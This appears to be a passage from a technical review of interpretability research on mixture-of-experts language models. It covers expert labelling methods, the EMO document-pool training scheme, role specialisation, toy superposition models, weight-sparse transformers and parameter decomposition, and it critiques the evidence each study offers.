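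The result is less clear than the labels suggest. Each autoencoder had about a million features for 128 experts, so an expert in layer 30 dominated roughly 9,000 of them on average. A word cloud of that many features shows the most common themes and hides rare ones. An autoencoder this large might also learn separate features for the same concept when different experts produce it, which would make the experts look more distinct than they are.

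Tangtartharakul and Storrs compared which images are routed to an expert with which images it responds to most strongly, using small image models. The models had 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of them active for each image, and about 46 million weights in total. Judged by routing, experts seemed to specialise in animals or man-made things, and sometimes in a single category. The researchers then bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert and recorded how strongly each expert responded. An expert that had seemed to specialise in deer responded most to grainy images with fine detail, whatever they showed. Strong routing scores didn't correspond to strong responses in any simple way.

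This is a clear reason not to infer an expert's function from its inputs. Human descriptions of the images, such as "animal-related" or "long/thin", accounted for 42 to 54% of the variation in routing scores but only 13 to 20% of the variation in response strength, so the experts' responses were much harder to put into words than their inputs. However, the router would never have sent many of the images to the expert being tested, so some of the preferences may play no part in normal use. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also doubt that the findings transfer directly to large models.

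### Labelling experts automatically

Herbst and colleagues give the most optimistic account, and think one sentence is enough to describe most experts. To write that sentence, they ranked passages by how much the expert added to the token's vector, measured as the routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector. They gave a language model 20 of the top passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and it proposed a label. A second model then had to use the label to distinguish ten more top passages from ten passages taken from other experts.

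Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, the measure Subramanian and colleagues used for their modules. The labels describe narrow jobs more often than subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks, and that earlier researchers were wrong to look for either broad domains or individual tokens.

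Such labels describe what an expert does when it is most active. Herbst and colleagues took 40 passages per expert from a sample of two million tokens. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of those tokens. Even within the 40 passages, labels could miss much of the pattern. One expert's label mentioned abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle".

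Lasy and colleagues tested labels on ordinary passages instead. Their own method, RouterInterp, starts from the 45 features that best predict an expert's selection. For each feature, a language model receives passages in which the router chose the expert and passages in which the feature was present but the router chose others. The model then writes one description of the expert, which may list several unrelated cases. A second model uses this description to try to pick out the 15 in every 100 passages that contain a token routed to the expert.

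| Source of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

These F1 scores aren't comparable with the earlier 0.8. Always answering "yes" scores 0.67 when there are ten passages of each kind, but only 0.26 when 15 in 100 are positive. The new test also counts every token the router sends to an expert, including those to which the expert adds little. Herbst and colleagues' labels might therefore describe an expert's main contribution correctly and still fail to predict its selection, but they don't fully describe when the expert is active. On OLMoE, 19% of them were so narrow that they scored zero.

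RouterInterp is better, though far from reliable. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, it found 64% of the passages that involved the expert, and 47% of the passages it picked were correct. Its descriptions also get longer as the number of features grows, so some of the accuracy comes from giving up the simplicity that made experts attractive.

### Do the labels predict an expert's effect?

Herbst and colleagues also used their labels to make predictions about new text. For example, in the sentence "We need to address the elephant in the room", an expert on idioms should become active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. The researchers wrote 20 such cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word. In most cases, the labelled expert came first or at least in the top eight.

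OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, however, and the others contribute nothing, so any active expert that helps the target word at all is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert was inactive 80% of the time, but a randomly chosen expert would be inactive 87.5% of the time. The useful evidence is that the router chose the labelled expert consistently on its own prompts and rarely on the others, which shows that the labels are informative about routing. This is weaker evidence about the expert's effect, because the researchers calculated contributions without removing or changing an expert.

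Their other argument for narrow tasks has a similar problem. They sorted the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 groups and measured how far the words an expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But they measured it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can never increase when groups are merged. Finer groups would therefore tend to give higher scores even for a broad specialist, so only the size of the increase is informative.

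### Are the neurons inside experts cleaner?

Herbst and colleagues argue that experts should be readable because the neurons inside them are less polysemantic than those in dense models. They tested six dense and six MoE models on 58 concepts, such as "verb", "denominator of a fraction" and "start of a loop". For each concept, they trained probes that used only a few neurons, sometimes just one. Probes on dense models often needed several neurons to recognise a concept, while in MoE models a single neuron often came close to a perfect score. OLMoE, with about one billion active weights, did clearly better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with seven times as many.

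The comparison reports only the best result for each concept, taken from the best layer of a dense model or the best expert in any layer of an MoE model. This gives MoE models many more chances to produce a good result.

| Model | Type | Candidates for the best probe | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 352,256 |
| OLMoE | MoE | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 36 | 350,208 |
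| Mixtral | MoE | 256 | 3,670,016 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |

The best of 1,024 scores will usually be higher than the best of 32, even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. Chance can raise the top score further if the best neuron is chosen and scored on the same data, and the paper describes only a training set and a test set.

The probes for an expert also used only the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router may already have done most of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens reaching an expert are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but do not describe rebalancing them after this filter.

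Lasy and colleagues also found cleaner results in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts, with Qwen3-30B-A3B ahead of Mixtral. The number of neurons can't explain this, since it is similar in both models. But Qwen3-30B-A3B had 24 times as many candidates, and its router filters tokens more strictly. The evidence supports only the claim that, for most of these concepts, an MoE model has at least one neuron that is clean on the tokens that reach it. It remains open whether the average neuron is cleaner. They cite an experiment with toy models in which experts were more monosemantic than comparable dense networks. A fairer test on real models would divide a dense layer's neurons into the same number of groups, choose the winner on separate data and count the clean neurons instead of reporting the best.

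### Domains that cross expert boundaries

If an expert has neurons for several purposes, the neuron may be the better unit for studying domains. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored every neuron in six MoE models by how much it adds to the layer's output on a given kind of text:

importance = √(Σ (p·a)²) · ‖w‖  (sum over all tokens)

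where p is the routing weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation and w is the vector through which it adds to the output. They used texts on mathematics, medicine, code and other domains, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Random selections would share about 6%.

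Format mattered too. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons on average, so some of the apparent specialisation by subject may be specialisation by format.

Neurons for a given domain are concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contain neurons for other domains. This is a more mixed result than the paper's title, which suggests that experts are the wrong place to look. On average, a domain was over-represented in 13 to 23% of the experts, depending on the model, and these experts held 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for that domain alone. The router also sent them more text from that domain than from others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but by under 4 points in the older Qwen1.5 model.

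Zhou and colleagues' importance score includes the routing weight, so a neuron can score highly simply because the router often selects its expert. When they corrected for how often each expert was used, the link between an expert's neurons and its routing weakened but remained positive in every model (median correlations fell from between 0.37 and 0.67 to between 0.16 and 0.38).

### Which findings can be true together

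Most of these results could be true of a single expert. For example, an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B might process one token in sixteen. Some of those tokens would come from Java programs, and the rest from recipes, news and legal texts whose hidden states are similar in the directions the router uses. The expert would be one of eight active on each of these tokens. It would supply the largest part of several features on Java code but add little on most of the other tokens.

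A researcher who lists the features that predict when this expert is selected will find a mixture of unrelated topics, as Lasy and colleagues did. A researcher who measures its largest contributions will find Java, as Zhuo and colleagues did, and a label based on the passages where it is most active will also be "Java". A search for the neurons that matter for code will find many in this expert and others elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' account explains how the tokens came to be sent to this expert.

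This picture is a hypothesis, because none of these studies measured both what experts receive and what they contribute for the same experts. Lasy and colleagues examined OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, while Zhuo and colleagues examined Qwen3-30B-A3B. If experts in the Qwen model also receive unrelated topics but contribute mainly to one, the two findings fit together. If examining the rarer features shows that their contributions are equally scattered, the labels mostly result from looking at the peaks.

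Two stronger claims conflict with the evidence, whatever the result of that test. Herbst and colleagues call MoE models "inherently interpretable at the expert level", but a short label for an expert doesn't predict when the router will use it. Wang and colleagues' title calls specialisation a myth, but experts do differ consistently in what they contribute and which domains they favour. In the paper, they argue more narrowly that the pattern of specialisation follows hidden states and often makes no sense to people.

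Removing experts would test the labels more directly. Lasy and colleagues cite work in which a model kept most of its ability to write code after half its experts were deleted, and other work in which switching off a few experts changed whether a model refused harmful requests. These experiments show that some experts matter for a behaviour, but not that they do nothing else. To support a label such as "Java", researchers would have to show that deleting the expert harms the model's performance on Java code much more than on other text. Herbst and colleagues recommend such tests before anyone relies on a label.

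Experts also never work alone in these models, so labelling every expert correctly still wouldn't explain what they do in combination. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying the sets of experts that process a token together, or the path a token takes through the layers. A layer that picks eight of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible sets, so people could interpret them only if a much smaller number of recurring patterns accounted for most of the routing.

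## Training models so that their parts can be separated

A standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model picks experts anew for every token. Over one task, it uses most or all of them, in far more combinations than people could study. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained their model, EMO, to use fewer combinations. It learns groups of experts that still work without the rest.

### One pool of experts per document

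The words in a document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts. The router first computes its usual shares pₜ(i) for every token t and expert i. EMO averages them over the document's T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages:

pool = the d experts with the largest (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

It then sets the shares of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest:

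p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j)  (sum over the experts j in the pool)

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one, and the pool holds two. The first token's shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second token's are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. The averages are 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.25, so the pool consists of the first two experts. The second token would have gone to the fourth expert, but now goes to the second, whose rescaled share is 0.75. Over many documents, this restriction leads groups of experts to handle whole subjects together. The method requires document boundaries but no subject labels.

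A smaller pool makes the rule stricter. EMO activates eight experts per token, so a pool of eight would send every token in a document to the same experts, while a pool of all the experts would give a standard MoE. In a shorter training run with pools of 32 throughout, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, when it ran with 32 experts, but only 33.6% with all 128. Because the model had adapted to one pool size, Wang, Bhagia and Min draw a random pool size for every document, which raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all 128.

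The pool also conflicts with load balancing, which keeps a router from leaving experts unused. EMO's balancing penalty is

penalty = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts that the router can choose from, fᵢ is expert i's fraction of the tokens and Pᵢ is its average routing share. The penalty is 1 if all experts receive equal use. EMO has 127 such experts, plus one that processes every token. If the penalty covers a single document that spreads its tokens evenly over a pool of 32, it comes to 127 × 32 × (1/32)², or about 4. Training can lower it only by spreading the document over more experts, which is what the pool is meant to prevent.

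Developers often compute this penalty on a few documents at a time to reduce communication between processors. Training EMO this way was unstable, so the final version computes f across many more documents. If the experts are used evenly across all of those documents, the penalty is 1, even when each document uses only a few experts.

### Deleting most of the experts

EMO has about 14 billion weights and uses one billion of them for each token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained both EMO and a standard mixture-of-experts (MoE) model of the same design on the same trillion tokens. GSM8K consists of math word problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

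| | Nine multiple-choice tests | Five tests with written answers | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MoE | 63.9 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 19.3 | 13.9 |
| EMO | 63.1 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |

EMO probably performs slightly worse than the standard model, although the paper claims that the two perform equally well. EMO scores slightly higher on MMLU but lower on the other four measures, and it gets about one-seventh fewer answers right on GSM8K. Models trained on 130 billion tokens show the same pattern.

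To test whether groups of experts can work alone, the researchers used some of the questions in each subject to rank the experts by average routing share, deleted all but the top ones in every layer, and tested the model on the remaining questions. EMO's MMLU score fell from 42.8% with all 128 experts to 41.4% with 32, 39.9% with 16 and 36.1% with eight. The standard MoE lost about 10 points with 32 experts and 15 with 16. The 15-point loss left it close to the 25% expected from guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing the experts did not solve this problem. Given a question about how long two friends slept, the standard model with eight experts produced a string of repeated numbers, while EMO with eight experts worked through the question and got the right answer.

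These averages leave out the category "other", which mixes subjects. In the shorter training run, EMO's groups of 32 and eight experts did worse on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min regard this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. That is a fair reading, but the result also means that the averages only apply to people who know which subject they need.

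Developers may be able to get some of this benefit without training a model from scratch. A standard MoE trained with document pools for only its last 50 billion tokens scored 38.8% on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with 41.4% for EMO and roughly 32% for the unmodified model.

### Which subjects the pools represent

Wang, Bhagia and Min also sorted tokens from 12,000 documents into groups with similar routing. The standard model's groups were mostly grammatical categories, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO's groups corresponded to subjects, such as health, news reporting and US politics.

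Training forces tokens from one document to share experts, so part of this result follows from the design. But it doesn't force two separate documents about health to share them, and a much larger sample of web pages, sorted into 24 subjects, gives better evidence that they do. In the standard model, the similarity in average routing between two subjects was above 0.6 for most pairs. In EMO it was mostly below 0.4, especially in the later layers, and related subjects had more similar routing than unrelated ones.

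The deletion test shows that a subject's experts are enough for that subject, but not that they are necessary, because the other experts may contain the same knowledge. Testing whether they are necessary would mean deleting only the health experts and checking whether answers about health get worse while answers about history do not. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off the experts associated with adult content in products for children, or restricting access to the experts that contain risky biomedical knowledge. Both ideas would work only if the remaining experts lacked that knowledge, which has not been tested.

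They also suggest monitoring which experts a model uses. If the model answers a maths question with experts associated with creative writing, that is a reason to investigate. This check could be useful even without a description of what each expert computes.

### Fixing the roles in advance

EMO learns its own divisions, whereas FlexOlmo (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) relies on domains that people define beforehand. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe this kind of design as one in which developers divide the training data into domains such as mathematics or biomedicine, train separate experts on them and merge the experts into one model. People then know which data shaped each expert, unlike in EMO. But the domains need labels, which can be ambiguous or hard to obtain, and a fixed list may not suit a new subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min also argue that fixed domains limit overall performance,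 but they compare EMO with standard MoE and dense models, not with FlexOlmo.

Knowing an expert's assigned domain or role doesn't guarantee that people can explain the model's answers. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this with small classifiers that combine several kinds of input. One of their datasets, ENRICO, pairs screenshots of apps with outline drawings of the same screens. The model has four experts, which respectively handle information found only in the screenshot, information found only in the drawing, information the two share, and information that emerges only from their combination. During training, noise sometimes replaces one of the inputs. The screenshot expert's output should change when noise replaces the screenshot, but not when it replaces the drawing.

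The researchers used a heat-map method to mark the input features that seemed to matter most for an answer. If the explanation is faithful, deleting the marked features should lower the model's score for that answer more than deleting random ones, and keeping only the marked features should preserve the score better than keeping only random ones. The table shows these two advantages over random features on ENRICO. "Separation" is a training penalty on similarity between the experts' internal vectors.

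| Training | Advantage when deleting | Advantage when keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Neither roles nor separation | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Roles only | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Separation only | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Roles and separation | 29.1 | 16.2 |

Assigning roles without separating the experts gave slightly less faithful explanations than doing neither. Doing both gave the best results, but they varied by 10 to 11 points over three runs, so the small lead in the last column means little. Kim and colleagues conclude that roles work best together with separation. But the roles may not be needed, because a standard sparse MoE without them scored 29.0 and 27.0 on ENRICO when trained with the separation penalty. This model had a different architecture, so the comparison isn't exact.

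The researchers tested the roles directly on artificial data, where they knew which expert should handle each case. The correct expert received 16% to 31% of the routing weight without the penalty, depending on the role, and 27% to 42% with it. An equal division among the four experts would give each 25%, so even with the penalty, the correct expert received only moderately more than an equal share.

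### More experts, fewer shared directions

Another approach is to change how much each expert has to represent. Elhage and colleagues built toy models that compress many features into a few dimensions. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) extends these models by dividing the dimensions among experts. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other because they never share a vector.

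The models had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. The dense model stored more than one feature per dimension, which is superposition, while the MoE models tended to stay close to one. Dividing the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 and then 20 experts reduced the number of features per dimension further.

The abstract suggests that MoE models could become more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". But in the experiments, the dense model reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Superposition helped the dense model by letting it store more features.

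Chaudhari and colleagues also use "monosemantic" in an unusual sense, to mean that feature directions overlap little, not that each neuron responds to one feature. Even directions at right angles can each involve several neurons, so the result only indirectly supports the finding of Herbst and colleagues that single neurons match concepts better in MoE models. Even in the toy setting, 461 of 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly in models with ten experts and ordinary random starting weights.

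They also prove that an MoE could avoid superposition completely if it had a separate expert for every possible set of active features. This is impractical, because 100 features, of which five can be active at once, would require about 75 million experts.

Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge the limits of these experiments. The features are artificial and independent, and the networks copy their input instead of predicting text and have no attention. Most of the models use one expert at a time. It is uncertain whether the findings transfer to real MoE models.

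Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies similar ideas to language models and greatly increases the number of experts. Chaudhari and colleagues write that the number approaches the size of a vocabulary, and that people can edit the model's abilities by controlling which experts are active. If ordinary experts are hard to label because each has to cover many topics, much narrower ones should be easier. But people would need tens of thousands of labels instead of a hundred or so, and would still have to work out how the experts combine.

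*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the experts and the router, in a model called MoE-X. Its experts are wide and use the ReLU function, so many neurons can be completely inactive for a given token. Its router favours experts with more interpretable activations, whereas a standard router is trained only for performance and balance. Wang, Bhagia and Min point out that neither design ensures a group of experts can work without the others.

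### Penalties that push neurons into clusters

Networks without experts can also learn a more modular structure. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes two ways to encourage neurons to form groups, with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. One adds a clustering term to the training loss, and the other starts training from weights that already form clusters. In small fully connected networks, both produced clearer clusters with little drop in accuracy.

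In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suspect that ordinary training produces few modules because it doesn't depend on the positions of neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. Using a method called brain-inspired modular training, they found modular networks for many simple tasks, including symbolic formulas and small classification problems. But neuron positions can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling the neurons of a modular network makes its modules harder to see in a diagram without removing them.

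Both methods shape a network's connections, but Béna and Goodman's experiments showed that this doesn't guarantee that each cluster has its own function. People would still have to find out whether it does.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed connections much more drastically. They trained small language models on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had only about one in a thousand left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

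They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For every task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of neurons and other small components, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with the same overall prediction error. Disabling only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task.

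One circuit selects a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from that position. The copied signal determines the closing mark. The computation needs nine connections.

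A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far:

depth signal = number of open brackets / number of tokens

If the signal exceeds a threshold, the model treats the list as nested and closes two brackets. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, two open brackets among ten tokens give a signal of 0.2, so the model closes both. If the same list grows to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05, and the model wrongly closes only one.

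Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the complete model. It also occurred in dense models of similar ability. The researchers could cause the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Very few studies of separable networks show that a description of the parts can predict how the whole network will fail on new inputs.

The successes come from three tasks, which the researchers chose because they looked simple. They interpreted the circuits by hand, spending about a working day on each task. Circuits for harder tasks still contained components with several functions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their average is an imperfect way to check that a circuit reflects what the model does. Drori, who trained similar models, published a 2026 post titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable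 yet unfaithful".

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has simpler circuits and is more capable. But the researchers haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect such models ever to be as capable as the best dense ones.

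### Describing one weight at a time

Each circuit explains one task, but its weights may also serve other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied when a single weight matters across all the kinds of text a model was trained on. They set the weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python conditions to describe those places, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".

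To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the description applied. If L₀ is the model's error with the weight intact, L₁ the error without it, and L₂ the error after this partial restoration, then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

They also restored the weight only where the description did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. Suppose the first test recovers 90% of the lost performance and the second recovers 5%. The score is the lower of 0.90 and 1 − 0.05, which is 0.90. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all tokens. The token limit excludes descriptions that succeed only because they cover nearly everything.

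The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing description. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new text samples is reliably high.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 9.0 | 1.5 |
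| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity makes single weights easier to describe, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still lack a reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that "the great majority of parameters" in these models have explanations, but this includes the weights that are zero, which make up 98 to 99% of the total. The statement would be true even if nobody could explain any of the others.

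The figures may underestimate how many weights people could understand, because the Python conditions can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A description that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers. Its nine incoming weights received different descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The label "detects numbers" is correct for the neuron but doesn't show how its weights differ.

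### Removable and understandable

A part can be removable without being understandable. EMO's health experts can run without most of the other experts, but they still form a network with billions of weights, and nobody has described what each expert does. By contrast, the components that close strings in the sparse code model are easy to understand, but only nine of their 41 connections belong to that task, so deleting the components could disrupt other behaviour.

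| Approach | Largest model tested | Cost | Evidence that parts can be removed | Evidence that people can understand the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | 14 billion weights, 1 billion active | Up to 1.9 points on five measures | Loses 1.4 points on MMLU with a quarter of its experts | Groups of tokens with similar routing match subjects |
| Toy MoE models | 100 features, 20 dimensions | Higher error than a dense model | None | Feature directions overlap less |
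| Roles with a separation penalty | Small classifiers on frozen encoders | Less than 2 points | None | Heat maps are more faithful, but roles only weakly predict routing |
| Weight-sparse models | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | A circuit can do its task alone, and the task fails without it | Three circuits explained by hand, and 10 to 15% of nonzero weights reliably described |

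The largest model has the strongest evidence that its parts can be removed, but the weakest that they can be understood. EMO needs little extra compute because it constrains only which experts a document uses, not the computation inside them. Weight sparsity constrains the computation itself, which makes it readable but requires a great deal of extra compute. The two methods could in principle be combined, and Gao and colleagues consider weight-sparse MoE models a promising direction.

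### Separating a model after training

The alternative is to leave training alone and take the finished model apart. Sparse autoencoders do this with a model's activations, and parameter decomposition does something similar with the weights. Parameter decomposition splits a matrix into simpler components,

W = C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …

and looks for a split in which only a few components matter for any one input. Both methods can study a model that people already use, without making it less capable.

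Gao and colleagues object that circuits built from such learned features may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. They cite one study whose circuits of autoencoder features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Another study traced many behaviours in production models but couldn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim raise a similar doubt about parameter decomposition, whose components may partly be products of the method's training objective. Reading the raw weights of a sparse model avoids this problem.

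But these papers don't show that training for sparsity gives clearer results than decomposing a dense model does. Gao and colleagues compared the circuits in sparse models with circuits made of a dense model's raw neurons, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared sparse weights with raw dense weights. Superposition is expected to make a dense model's raw neurons and weights hard to read. A fairer test would decompose the dense model first, then compare it with a sparse model of equal ability.

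A sparse model is also a different model from the one people want to understand. Gao and colleagues have a preliminary solution, which they call bridges. They start with a trained dense model, then train a sparse model and small translators that convert activations between the two models at every layer. Researchers can then find a readable component in the sparse model, change it and translate the change into the dense model.

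Changing the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, to a signal for lines that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and both tests used the same kind of simple code task as the original circuits.
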